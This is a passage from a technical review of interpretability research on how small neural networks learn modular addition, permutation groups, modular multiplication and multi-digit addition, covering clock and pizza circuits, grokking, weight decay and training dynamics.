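In 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza circuits are two versions of the same algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer to an addition modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the answer to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only one number from 0 to 90 is on both lists, and that is 10. Each list is a coset, so the theorem finds the answer by intersecting cosets. This works because 7 and 13 have no common factor and multiply to 91.

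A prime modulus has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues loosen the idea of a coset. A wave of frequency 11 on the numbers modulo 66 repeats every 6 steps, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6, which form an exact coset. Modulo 67, a wave of the same frequency has slightly different values at these numbers, such as 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12. It stays positive for 16 steps of 6 in either direction from 0. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers in such a run an approximate coset. In their algorithm, the neurons for each frequency pick out approximate cosets that contain a + b, and adding up several frequencies singles out the number that has a high value at all of them.

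McCracken and colleagues prove that neurons in the first layer activate only on approximate cosets, provided that their weights are waves. This adds little to the statement that the weights are waves, because the numbers around the peak of any wave form an approximate coset, and the definition of an approximate coset allows a run of numbers long enough to cover the whole group. They acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem.

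The comparison with the exact theorem is also loose. In the example with 7 and 13, neither remainder identifies the answer alone, so both are needed. Modulo a prime, however, a single frequency is enough to identify it.

Addition modulo a composite number provides better evidence. McCracken and colleagues trained thousands of networks to add modulo 66, and networks of all the designs were more likely to learn a frequency if it had exact cosets. Neither the clock nor the pizza formula predicts this. Still, many networks learned just one such frequency alongside others without exact cosets, and McCracken and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the neurons that used the two kinds of frequency.

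### How many frequencies a network needs

McCracken and colleagues also estimate the number of frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks m frequencies at random and adds up their waves with equal weight, so that the right answer scores m. A wrong answer comes close to this score only if it lies near the peak of every wave. Each further frequency makes that less likely by a roughly constant factor, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to n. The number of frequencies therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of n. The right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ (here a probability, not a representation), if

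m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a lead of about 16% of the top score and a probability of one half, this simplifies to m > ln n. That means more than 4.1 frequencies for n = 59, 4.7 for n = 113 and 8.5 for n = 5,000. Nanda and colleagues' main network, with n = 113, has five key frequencies, which fits well, but requiring a lead of 50% would raise the minimum to 11.3. The formula therefore predicts how the number of frequencies grows with n, but the number itself depends on the chosen lead. The derivation also approximates the cosines by parabolas, so it is closer to an estimate than a strict proof.

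McCracken and colleagues tested the growth rate by training hidden-layer networks with moduli up to 4,999 and transformers with moduli up to 4,013. As predicted, logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of frequencies, and the curves for clocks and pizzas were nearly identical. The calculation behind the prediction starts from a sum of waves cos(ω(a+b−c)), the form that Nanda and colleagues had already found in the logits, so these results do not favour the new account over the older ones.

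Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception. They use every available frequency, so the number of frequencies grows in proportion to n. An algorithm defined by a logarithmic number of frequencies therefore does not describe every network that learns to add. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, so attention is not the reason transformers use few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the reduction occurs.

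### The shape of the pre-activations

Later in 2025, the same group compared the networks' internal geometry. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, started from the finding that a first-layer neuron's pre-activation is approximately a wave in a plus a wave in b:

cos(ωa + φ₁) + cos(ωb + φ₂)

For each input pair, the pre-activations of all the neurons with one frequency can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron, the two numbers cos(ωa) + cos(ωb) and sin(ωa) + sin(ωb) determine all the coordinates. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, so the points for all input pairs fill a disc. If φ₁ and φ₂ are independent, the coordinates depend on four numbers, the cosine and sine of each input's angle, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a ring. Adding the coordinates for a to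 those for b maps the torus onto the disc.

A true clock would add the angles before the neurons, so its points would lie on a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the pre-activations have the form above. They then examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a pizza and a clock. In both, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance for the frequency they examined, and the points formed the same disc. This result is more informative for the supposed clock, because its trained attention could have produced another shape, while constant attention almost inevitably produces a disc.

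Networks that join the two embeddings end to end, as the main network of Chughtai and colleagues does, had a torus instead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues counted holes to compare the shapes across many seeds. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and a hollow interior. Both kinds of transformer mostly had discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later ones. Networks with a torus went directly from the torus to a circle.

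They also compared hundreds of trained networks with a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical:

| Designs compared | Input pair at which each neuron peaks | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and trained attention | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Trained attention and joined embeddings | 0.17 | 1.10 | 1.24 |

The neurons of the two transformers peak at very similar inputs, usually with a close to b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two are very close on every measure, although in their own table they call the difference of 0.78 in gradient symmetricity very strong. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures classifies every network correctly, but both separate the two designs on average.

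### What counts as the same algorithm

McCracken and colleagues compare clocks and pizzas to two programs that follow the same search strategy but store their intermediate results differently. In their view, the two procedures differ only in implementation. Zhong and colleagues work at a more detailed level. They define a pizza by the factor in its logits, because the circuits that produce this factor vary. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues classify networks by their pre-activations.

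The same network can count as a pizza by one definition and a clock by the other. For example, Yip and colleagues' main network has pizza-like neurons but logits closer to a clock's. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues also report both patterns in both designs, with pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like products in later layers and the logits.

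The disagreement is partly substantive. If the pre-activations formed an exact disc, each would contain the factor cos(ω(a−b)/2). A ReLU neuron without a bias preserves the magnitude of this factor, so the logits would contain it too. But the trained-attention network of Zhong and colleagues showed no such dependence when they left it with one circle. Something the disc omits must account for the difference, most likely attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues observe that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity in these networks, giving a few neurons an additional wave in a + b. Nanda and colleagues had similarly found that two of their four attention heads supplied products to the neurons. The disc therefore describes most of the neurons' input, but the small remainder affects the output.

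Which description is more useful depends on the prediction. Clocks and pizzas can be treated alike when predicting how the number of frequencies grows with n, but not when predicting which additions will fail in a damaged network, because a pizza with one circle fails on nearly opposite inputs. A direct test of whether the products from attention matter would be to fix a trained clock's attention at equal weights. If they do matter, the dependence on a − b should appear.

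McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group, not just addition, learn circuits based on exact or approximate cosets. They tested only addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for permutations. A test on other groups would need a definition of approximate cosets that some networks could fail to meet. It would also have to examine how the neurons work together, because the S5 networks that Wu and colleagues could not explain also had coset neurons.

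## Why does training arrive at these circuits?

Networks trained from different seeds use different frequencies or irreps, but nearly every neuron ends up with only one. The task doesn't require this, because *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs a network that adds every pair correctly although its weights are not concentrated on any frequency. Training must therefore favour solutions in which each neuron uses a single frequency or irrep. To find out why, some researchers have tracked the circuit while it forms, and others have proved what training must produce in simplified networks.

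### What the finished circuit reveals about grokking

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five key frequencies of their finished network, they could measure how much earlier versions of it relied on them. They defined two measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the terms in cos(ω(a+b)) and sin(ω(a+b)) at the key frequencies. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task alone.
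- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the logits lose the key frequencies and keep everything else. It is low while the network can answer from memory, and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

The second measure assumes that memorised answers are spread thinly over all frequencies, so that removing a few does little harm to them.

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on S5, where they kept or removed the ρ(ab) part of the neurons. Training had the same three phases in both networks:

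| Phase | Passes, modulo 113 | Passes, S5 | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | 0–2,000 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | 2,200–87,000 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | 87,000–120,000 | Levels off (modulo 113) or keeps rising (S5) | Falls further | Drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the training loss is already close to zero and the test loss is still high, so the usual loss curves barely change. The excluded loss, however, shows the network gradually replacing its memorised answers with the circuit. The test loss stays high because the memorised parts still add errors to the logits for unseen pairs, and it drops when training removes those parts. The jump in accuracy is thus the end of a gradual process. In all five of Nanda and colleagues' main runs, the network had finished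 memorising after about 1,400 passes, but the timing of the later phases varied.

The phases are less clear-cut for S5. The standard irrep appeared in the logits only when the phase called circuit formation was more than half over. Keeping only the ρ(ab) part also improves a finished ρ-set circuit, so a gap between restricted and test loss doesn't have to come from memorisation. In another run, the test loss dropped, levelled off while a five-dimensional irrep formed at around 100,000 passes, and then dropped again.

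Both measures require knowing the key frequencies, which are identified only after training. Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this requirement by calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest. They acknowledge that they still can't predict when the test loss will drop.

### The part played by weight decay

When the training loss is close to zero, it hardly changes the weights any more, and weight decay becomes the main influence on them. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and faster during cleanup. Their explanation is that the circuit reaches the same training loss with smaller weights than memorisation does. The circuit uses the same few waves for every pair of inputs, while a memorising network has to store something about each pair.

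In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, so there was no sign of a circuit forming, and the network didn't generalise. However, dropout can replace weight decay. Thilak and colleagues argued in 2022 that grokking can also occur without any explicit penalty, because of an instability in the optimiser that may have a similar effect.

The amount of training data matters for the same reason, since memorising more pairs takes larger weights, while the circuit needs the same weights however many pairs there are. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs modulo 113 had not generalised after 40,000 passes. With 30% to 50% they grokked, and with 60% or more they generalised without a delay. Networks needed five times the usual weight decay modulo 53, where there are fewer pairs to memorise. But the number of pairs can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained on 10%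 of the pairs modulo 401 never generalised. That is about 16,000 pairs, four times as many as were enough modulo 113.

### The largest lead for a given size of weights

Morwani and colleagues asked which network would be best if small weights were the only consideration. They score each network by its margin, which is the right answer's smallest lead on any input pair. Larger weights increase the lead, so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size. A 2019 theorem by Wei and colleagues connects the margin to training. As the penalty on weights shrinks towards zero, the margin of the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the largest possible for weights of that total size.

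Their theorem on modular addition covers networks with one hidden layer, squared activations and no biases, trained on the complete table for a prime p. With at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network with the largest margin has two properties:

- Each active neuron's three lists are waves of one shared frequency, and their phases satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 occurs in at least one neuron.

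The first property is the one Gromov used to write weights by hand. Here it follows from the requirement of a large margin.

The proof begins by replacing the best wrong answer with the average wrong answer. This can only increase the lead, and it makes the problem easier because the new lead is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons. On average over all input pairs, a neuron's contribution is proportional to

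Σⱼ û(j) · v̂(j) · ŵ(−j), with j running over the non-zero frequencies

where û, v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier coefficients of its lists for a, b and the answer. Each term multiplies three coefficients, while the limit on the weights applies to the sum of their squares. This rewards concentration. A neuron that divides its weight equally between two frequencies contributes 2 × (½)^1.5, or about 71%, of what it could contribute with one.

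The network must then combine such neurons so that all wrong answers tie, because only then is the average wrong answer as hard to beat as the highest-scoring one. In the earlier example modulo 7, adding the third and last frequency achieved this by bringing every wrong answer's score to −0.5. The same works for any prime, so a network that uses all frequencies at equal strength reaches the upper limit of the easier problem, and no network can do better. A network that lacks a frequency falls short because it can't make all the wrong answers tie.

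The theorem depends on an unusual way of measuring the weights. Ordinary weight decay adds up the squares of the weights, whereas Morwani and colleagues cube the length of each neuron's weight vector and add up the cubes. Doubling all the weights of a squared neuron multiplies its output by eight, and the cube of its length also grows eightfold. With cubes, the same total therefore gives the same output whether it is in one large neuron or spread over several small ones. With squares, splitting the same total equally between two neurons would leave only 71% of the output, which favours fewer neurons.

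When Morwani and colleagues trained a network with squared activations and their own penalty, it approached the predicted margin, and its neurons had almost perfectly pure waves. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, but the neurons of one trained to add modulo 71 came close to the predicted form. The strongest frequency typically had about 90% of the power in a neuron's embedding.

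A second theorem covers groups whose irreps can all be written with real matrices. If the network is wide enough and the group's characters satisfy a certain inequality, each neuron in a maximum-margin network uses one irrep, and every nontrivial irrep appears in some neuron. The inequality holds for the groups of permutations of up to five objects. For groups that don't satisfy it, each neuron still uses one irrep, but some irreps may be missing.

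This explains why each neuron has a single irrep, but not why trained networks have so few irreps overall. For S5, the theorem requires at least 1,190 neurons and predicts that all six nontrivial irreps appear, but Chughtai and colleagues' networks had 128 neurons and usually learned two. The theorems also describe the best possible network but don't show that training finds it. Because they assume training on the complete table, they can't explain why a network that has seen only part of it generalises.

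### A race between frequencies

In February 2026, He and colleagues analysed the training process for modular addition. Their theory assumes squared activations, training on the complete addition table, and very small random starting weights. At the start, every neuron contains a little of every frequency. While the weights remain small, each frequency in each neuron grows almost independently of the others.

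Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive similar equations for networks with separate weights for a and b. For one frequency in one neuron, let u, v and w be the sizes of the waves in the lists for a, b and the answer, and let δ = φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ be the amount by which their phases are misaligned. Without weight decay, the sizes change at the rates

du/dt = C·v·w·cos δ, dv/dt = C·u·w·cos δ, dw/dt = C·u·v·cos δ

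with the same constant C for all frequencies. The phases meanwhile turn so that δ moves towards zero, which produces the alignment that Gromov measured in trained networks.

Each size grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, so a small early lead becomes a large one. Suppose C is 1, the phases are aligned, and all three waves start at 0.010 for one frequency and at 0.009 for another. After 99 units of time, the first has grown to 1.0 and the second only to 0.083, so an 11% lead has become a twelvefold one. A frequency with badly misaligned phases can lose even if it starts larger, because it barely grows until its phases have turned toward alignment. He and colleagues prove that the frequency with the largest starting size and the smallest misalignment comes to dominate its neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine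 which frequency wins.

Weight decay adds a term −λu to the first equation and corresponding terms to the other two. If all three sizes equal x and the phases are aligned, x grows only if it starts above λ/C. With λ = 0.0095, the frequency that starts at 0.010 survives and the one that starts at 0.009 dies out. Wang and colleagues therefore describe weight decay as a survival threshold. If no frequency in a neuron passes the threshold, the neuron shrinks towards zero.

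In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained networks of 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23. Each trained neuron had one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies, with evenly spread phases and similar sizes. This agrees with the theory, although most of the theory is about neurons that use x² instead of ReLU. To see how much the difference matters, they replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴ and x⁸, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x and x³. The trained weights evidently rely on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, which it shares with x². Because the functions were swapped after training, the test doesn't show that training would follow the same course with ReLU and x².

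He and colleagues also calculated the logits of such a network when its activations are squared and its neurons cover all frequencies and phases evenly. The right answer has the highest logit, but 2a and 2b have smaller peaks, half as high above the rest. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer is 2, and the smaller peaks are at 3 and 1, the remainders of 10 and 8. These peaks occur because the network uses the same list for both inputs, which leaves the pizza's dependence on a − b in the logits. A network with separate lists can avoid them. Morwani and colleagues' optimal network does, since all its wrong answers have the same logit.

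### Grokking as the pruning of waves

He and colleagues used the same ideas to interpret a ReLU network trained on 75% of the table modulo 23 with strong weight decay. They divide its training into three stages:

1. The network memorises its training pairs, and its weights grow quickly. All frequencies in a neuron grow, at different speeds, so the memorising network already consists of impure waves.
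2. The leading frequency in each neuron continues to grow while weight decay removes the others, and the test loss falls sharply.
3. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly brings test accuracy close to 100%.

During memorisation, the network first learns the pairs whose mirror image is also in the training set, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, and gets worse on the remaining training pairs, which it learns later. Because it uses the same list for both inputs, it always gives a pair and its mirror image the same answer. By the end of memorisation, it therefore correctly answers every test pair whose mirror image it has memorised. With this split, that is roughly 70% of the test pairs, so test accuracy greatly overstates how far the network has generalised.

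Nanda and colleagues describe a separate circuit that replaces the memorising solution, whereas in this account the circuit emerges from the memorising solution as its neurons lose their extra frequencies. The weights in Nanda and colleagues' transformer shrank while the circuit formed, but the weights in this network were still growing when the test loss began to fall. The networks differ in design, modulus and share of training data, so both descriptions may be accurate. Neither has been proved, because He and colleagues' proofs assume training on the complete table, which leaves no unseen pairs.

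### From frequencies to irreps

In June 2026, He and colleagues extended their analysis to every finite group. Their theorem that each neuron settles on a single irrep supports part of GCR. It assumes squared activations, the complete table and random starting weights. The proof replaces gradient descent with gradient flow, in which the weights change continuously instead of in steps, and treats the logits as small while the neurons settle on their irreps.

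They show that, under these conditions, each neuron's weights move in a direction that increases a fixed function. The weights could come to rest at many points where a neuron mixes several irreps, but He and colleagues prove that the starting weights have probability zero of leading to such a point. The proof uses only the loss, so neurons specialise even without weight decay, given the complete table and squared activations.

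He and colleagues prove more for Abelian groups, in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter. The irrep that dominates a neuron at the start of training stays dominant, and the others decay exponentially. If the starting weights have no preferred direction, every nontrivial irrep is equally likely to dominate.

Trained networks don't always match this last result. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 66, the networks favoured frequencies with exact cosets, although addition modulo 66 is an Abelian group too. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the networks didn't meet its conditions, but something the theorem doesn't include must cause the preference.

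### Finding the waves in the data

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues objected that the February analysis writes the weights as waves from the start, and so assumes that waves are relevant to addition. This doesn't make its results wrong, because any list of numbers can be written as a sum of waves. But choosing a basis in which the equations separate so neatly requires knowing the answer in advance. Wang and colleagues instead derive the basis from what they call probability signatures, which are statistics of the training data.

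In the complete addition table, each value of a occurs equally often with every answer c, and so does each value of b. Neither input alone helps predict c, so the simplest terms in the gradient cancel. The most important remaining term depends on how b and c occur together for a given a. Since c is always b + a, these co-occurrences form a matrix that shifts every number by a.

Shifting by 1 and then by 5 has the same effect as shifting by 5 and then by 1. Because the order doesn't matter, the shift matrices share a set of eigenvectors, which are patterns that a shift only multiplies by a constant. After P shifts by 1, where P is the modulus, a pattern is back where it started, so its constant for a shift by 1 must equal 1 when raised to the power P. The only patterns that meet this condition are the Fourier waves. Each wave therefore evolves separately, which leads to the race between frequencies.

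The derivation requires small starting weights and an activation function that is smooth near zero and has a quadratic term there. This excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero. A further theorem shows that, for incomplete tables with some random labels, the leading part of the gradient is on average the same as for the complete table, up to a constant factor. It also bounds how far a particular sample can deviate from that average.

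Wang and colleagues tested the theory with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, on 80% of the table with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Fits all training labels, including the random ones; 0% on the test pairs |
| 0.0001 | Close to 100% on correct labels, random labels and test pairs |
| 0.0005 | Generalises and ignores the random labels |
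| 0.001 | Does not converge |

Most neurons shrank towards zero during training. The few that grew had nearly pure waves, and almost all of their growth came from the correctly labelled pairs, as expected under the threshold account.

The statistics also explain why the loss at first falls faster on random labels than on correct ones. With random labels, some answers happen to occur more often than others for a given a, and the network can use this to lower the loss without considering b. It can't do this with correct addition. Wang and colleagues also applied their method to XOR and report that the networks learned the frequencies it predicted. This is a useful test because the method starts from the data in order to handle tasks whose solution nobody has worked out.

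### Which frequencies will a given run learn?

Chughtai and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the starting weights might reveal a network's features before training. This is now possible in theory for individual neurons in a simple network. If the group is Abelian, the activations are squared, the table is complete and the starting weights are tiny, one can predict which frequency will dominate each neuron after training by comparing the neuron's frequencies at the start.

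This doesn't yet predict the key frequencies of a transformer. If each of 512 neurons were assigned one of the 56 frequencies modulo 113 independently and at random, the chance of any frequency being left out would be below 1%. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had 512 neurons but used only five frequencies, so its neurons' frequencies can't have been independent. The neurons all receive their inputs through one shared embedding, which the theory leaves out.

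The embedding may be why the network uses so few frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that an embedding followed directly by another matrix biases training towards products of low rank, and so towards few irreps. This fits McCracken and colleagues' finding that networks with one hidden layer use every frequency unless they have a trainable embedding. The transformer's embedding had 128 dimensions and all 56 frequencies need only 112, so lack of space isn't the reason. But no theorem here establishes how many frequencies will survive in such a network, or which ones.

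The predictions for S5 are even weaker. The results on gradient flow explain why a neuron settles on one irrep, but not why so many networks learn the standard irrep rather than sign-standard. Wu and colleagues' count of the neurons each circuit needs partly explains this, but the count is the same for every seed, so it can't explain why seeds differ. Network size also matters. Chughtai and colleagues found that some small networks learned the sign irrep early in training and discarded it late, apparently making room for a larger irrep.

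## What do networks learn when the task is not addition in a finite group?

The explanations of how networks learn modular addition and S5 rely on the fact that in a finite group, every element has an inverse and a finite table can list every product. Multiplication modulo a number, ordinary addition with carries, and the symmetries of an infinite tiling each lack at least one of these properties. Researchers have looked for circuits in networks trained on all three tasks, but the strength of their evidence varies widely.

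### Multiplication modulo a prime

Modulo a prime p, the numbers from 1 to p − 1 form a group under multiplication, and only 0 has no inverse. This group is addition in disguise. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through all six non-zero numbers:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

A number's discrete logarithm is the exponent that produces it. Multiplying two powers adds their exponents, so to multiply 6 by 4, we add 3 and 4. The sum is 7, which is 1 modulo 6, and the table gives 3 for exponent 1. This matches direct multiplication, since 24 divided by 7 leaves remainder 3. Multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with the numbers renamed, and multiplication modulo 113 is likewise addition modulo 112.

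Trained networks at first seemed to use something more complicated. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on multiplication modulo 97. The weights contained every Fourier frequency at about the same strength, with cosines stronger than sines, whereas transformers trained on addition had only a few strong frequencies.

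In June 2026, *The Discrete-Log Clock* traced the difference to the choice of basis. An example modulo 7 shows how this can happen. Suppose each number from 1 to 6 is assigned 1 if its discrete logarithm is even and −1 if it is odd, and 0 is assigned 0. From 1 to 6, the values are 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, and reproducing the full list takes all three ordinary frequencies at equal strength. Ordered by discrete logarithm, the same six values are 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, which is a single wave. A classical result about Gauss sums shows that, for every prime, the cosine and sine of one frequency in the discrete logarithm, taken together, are equally strong at every ordinary frequency.

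The paper trained a transformer of Nanda and colleagues' design on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, leaving out 0, and analysed the same weights in both orders:

| | Numerical order | Discrete-log order |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding (Gini coefficient, where 0 means evenly spread) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with more than 85% of their power in one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

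The key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Networks trained on ten primes between 59 and 113 had four to seven key frequencies each.

The discrete logarithm can also explain the strong cosines that Furuta and colleagues saw. The logarithms of a and −a differ by (p − 1)/2, so a wave with an even frequency has the same value at both numbers. In the ordinary Fourier basis, such a wave consists only of cosines. Cosines will therefore appear to dominate in a network with mostly even key frequencies, although the network needs at least one odd frequency to distinguish a from −a. Three of the four frequencies modulo 113 are even.

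The network's embedding has one row for each number, and training only has to fill in the rows, so the network doesn't calculate logarithms, despite the paper's title. The base could also be 5 instead of 3, because the powers of 5 modulo 7 also run through all the non-zero numbers. Changing the base would only renumber the frequencies.

The result is also less surprising than it looks because, as Power and colleagues noted, the two tasks are indistinguishable to a network. If networks use few frequencies to add modulo 112, they must also use few frequencies for this task.

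Furuta and colleagues had already found different evidence that the two tasks share an algorithm. They trained a transformer on addition, froze everything except its embedding and unembedding, and trained those two parts on multiplication. The network generalised sooner than one trained from scratch, and so did a network transferred from multiplication to addition. When they froze only the addition network's embedding, multiplication became harder to learn. One would expect these results if the inner layers combine angles in both tasks and only the placement of the numbers on the circles differs.

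*The Discrete-Log Clock* reports no deletions or replacements. Its measurements can't distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, because both have sparse embeddings and single-frequency neurons. It calls the mechanism universal, although only about 80% of seeds modulo 113 showed it, and it doesn't describe how the other networks multiply.

A flat spectrum is thus evidence of a complicated algorithm only if the basis suits the task. Furuta and colleagues found a mixture of the patterns for addition and multiplication in networks trained on ab + b. But ab + b equals (a + 1)b, so this task is also a multiplication, and a better basis might use the discrete logarithm of a + 1 for the first input and of b for the second. For polynomials that can't be factorised, they found no clear pattern. That could mean that there is no simple algorithm, or that nobody has tried the right basis.

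### When some numbers have no inverse

Modulo 15, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both equal 12, so no number can undo multiplication by 3. This means 3 has no inverse, and neither does 12. GCR scores a candidate answer c using the matrix of c⁻¹, so it can't score 12.

*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that networks learn modular multiplication by dividing the numbers into strata according to their greatest common divisor with the modulus. One stratum modulo 15 contains 3, 6, 9 and 12, the numbers divisible by 3 but not by 5. The product of any two of them is also in the stratum. The identity is 6, since 6 × 3 = 18, which is 3 modulo 15, and 6 × 12 = 72, which is 12. Every member also has a local inverse. For example, the inverse of 12 is 3, since 12 × 3 = 36, which is 6. The stratum is therefore a group, and a network can use its characters to score the answer 12.

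Every stratum is a group if the modulus is square-free, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. Modulo 4, by contrast, the stratum that contains only 2 has no identity, because 2 × 2 = 0.

The proposed algorithm has two stages. The network first computes the product's stratum, which depends only on the strata of the inputs. For instance, if one number shares only the factor 3 with the modulus 165 and another shares only the factor 5, the greatest common divisor of their product and 165 is always 15. The network then scores the candidates in that stratum as GCR would, using local inverses.

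Chen and colleagues' main model is a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the multiplication table modulo 165 = 3 × 5 × 11. They fitted the local characters to its logits, using only the frequencies that were strong in the embedding:

| Common divisor with 165 | Numbers in the stratum | Local identity | Variance in the logits explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 111 | 76.5% |
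| 5 | 20 | 100 | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 121 | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 45 | 95.2% |
| 33 | 4 | 66 | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | 55 | 99.4% |
| 165 | 1 | 0 | Not fitted |

The fit is poorest in the two largest strata, which contain 120 of the 165 numbers. The 99.4% means little, because with only two candidates, the fit is nearly perfect if the right one always leads by about the same amount. Each fit also compares only candidates within the correct stratum, so none of the percentages can show how the network excludes the other strata.

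The evidence for that stage comes from the attention heads. When Chen and colleagues sorted the inputs by stratum, one of the four heads showed blocks of attention to the input *a*, with edges that matched the strata. The other three heads had finer, periodic patterns, which could distinguish numbers within a stratum. In the matrix that the head with the block pattern uses to copy information, 4 of the 32 available directions account for 95% of the variance. Chen and colleagues conclude that this head routes the inputs to the right stratum. The block pattern recurred with other seeds and with the moduli 113, 143 and 154.

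They describe their evidence as "only correlational", and one of their results casts doubt on the need for routing by attention. A network without attention, which concatenated the two embeddings, performed equally well and generalised sooner. Its neurons must handle the strata themselves, and the transformer's neurons might do so too. An interchange intervention could test this by replacing the head's output for one pair with its output for a pair whose product lies in another stratum. If the head does the routing, the network's answer should move towards that other stratum.

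The strata may also be less separate than described. Chen and colleagues found that the network reuses frequencies across them. This makes sense because a wave in the discrete logarithm of a number's remainder modulo 11 is useful in all four strata whose members aren't multiples of 11. The remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11 together determine a number modulo 165, so the network could run three small multiplications in parallel and mark which remainders are zero, instead of treating each stratum separately. The published measurements don't rule this out.

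### Carrying digits

In ordinary addition, the network reads each number as a string of digits and writes the answer digit by digit from the left. Without carries, each column would be addition modulo 10, so the carries are the difficult part. For example, 55555 + 44444 is 99999, but 55555 + 44445 is 100000. Changing the last digit of one input here changes the whole answer, so the network has to account for the last digits before it writes the first digit of the answer.

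In decimal addition, each column can be in one of three states. If its two digits add up to 8 or less, it never passes on a carry. If they add up to 10 or more, it always does. If they add up to 9, the column is undecided and passes on a carry only if it receives one from the right. A block of columns has the state of its leftmost column, unless that column is undecided, in which case the next column to the right determines it, and so on. In 55555 + 44445, four columns add up to 9 and the last to 10, so the carry runs through all of them. The rule for combining states is associative and the undecided state is its identity, but this is another operation without inverses, because nothing can turn a decided state back into an undecided one.

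Such cascades are rare in random training data. A column adds up to 9 about 10% of the time, and the last column adds up to at least 10 about 45% of the time. So only about one five-digit sum in 22,000 has a carry that starts in the last column and runs through the other four.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer processes the digits in parallel streams, using different algorithms for different positions. They traced its high loss on one rare type of sum to the algorithm. A one-layer transformer of this kind gets about 1.3% of five-digit sums wrong. Transformers with two layers and three attention heads can do much better, and some made no errors on a million test sums. That result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3.7 per million at the 95% confidence level. Testing all ten billion possible sums of two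 five-digit numbers would take far more work than testing every entry in a finite group's operation table.

Researchers have since trained 46 transformers, most with two or three layers, on addition, subtraction or both, with extra cascades in the training data. Of these, 29 exceeded 99.99% accuracy, and they share the same basic circuit. Some attention heads determine the state of each column, and others add the digits of a column modulo 10. The network combines the states before it writes the first digit, and the last layer adds the resulting carry to each column's sum. The networks differ in which head does which job and in the number of spare copies.

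Such a circuit is called verified if it has passed interventions, even without a proven bound on its accuracy. For most of the accurate networks, the evidence comes from deletions and an automatic search for heads that attend to the right digits. Researchers ran more demanding tests on only four networks, copying activations from one sum to another and checking that the answer changed as it should under the algorithm.

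A further test kept only the parts in the circuit map and disrupted everything else. The circuit passed for addition. In a network that also subtracts, the test made some digits in subtraction answers wrong, because the map omitted several heads that carry information about borrowing. Deleting any one of these heads had almost no effect, since the others could replace it, but changing them together changed the digit. Restoring about ten parts repaired most of the damage, whereas adding random parts helped little until about 80 were added. Maps built from single deletions can therefore miss parts that matter only as a group.

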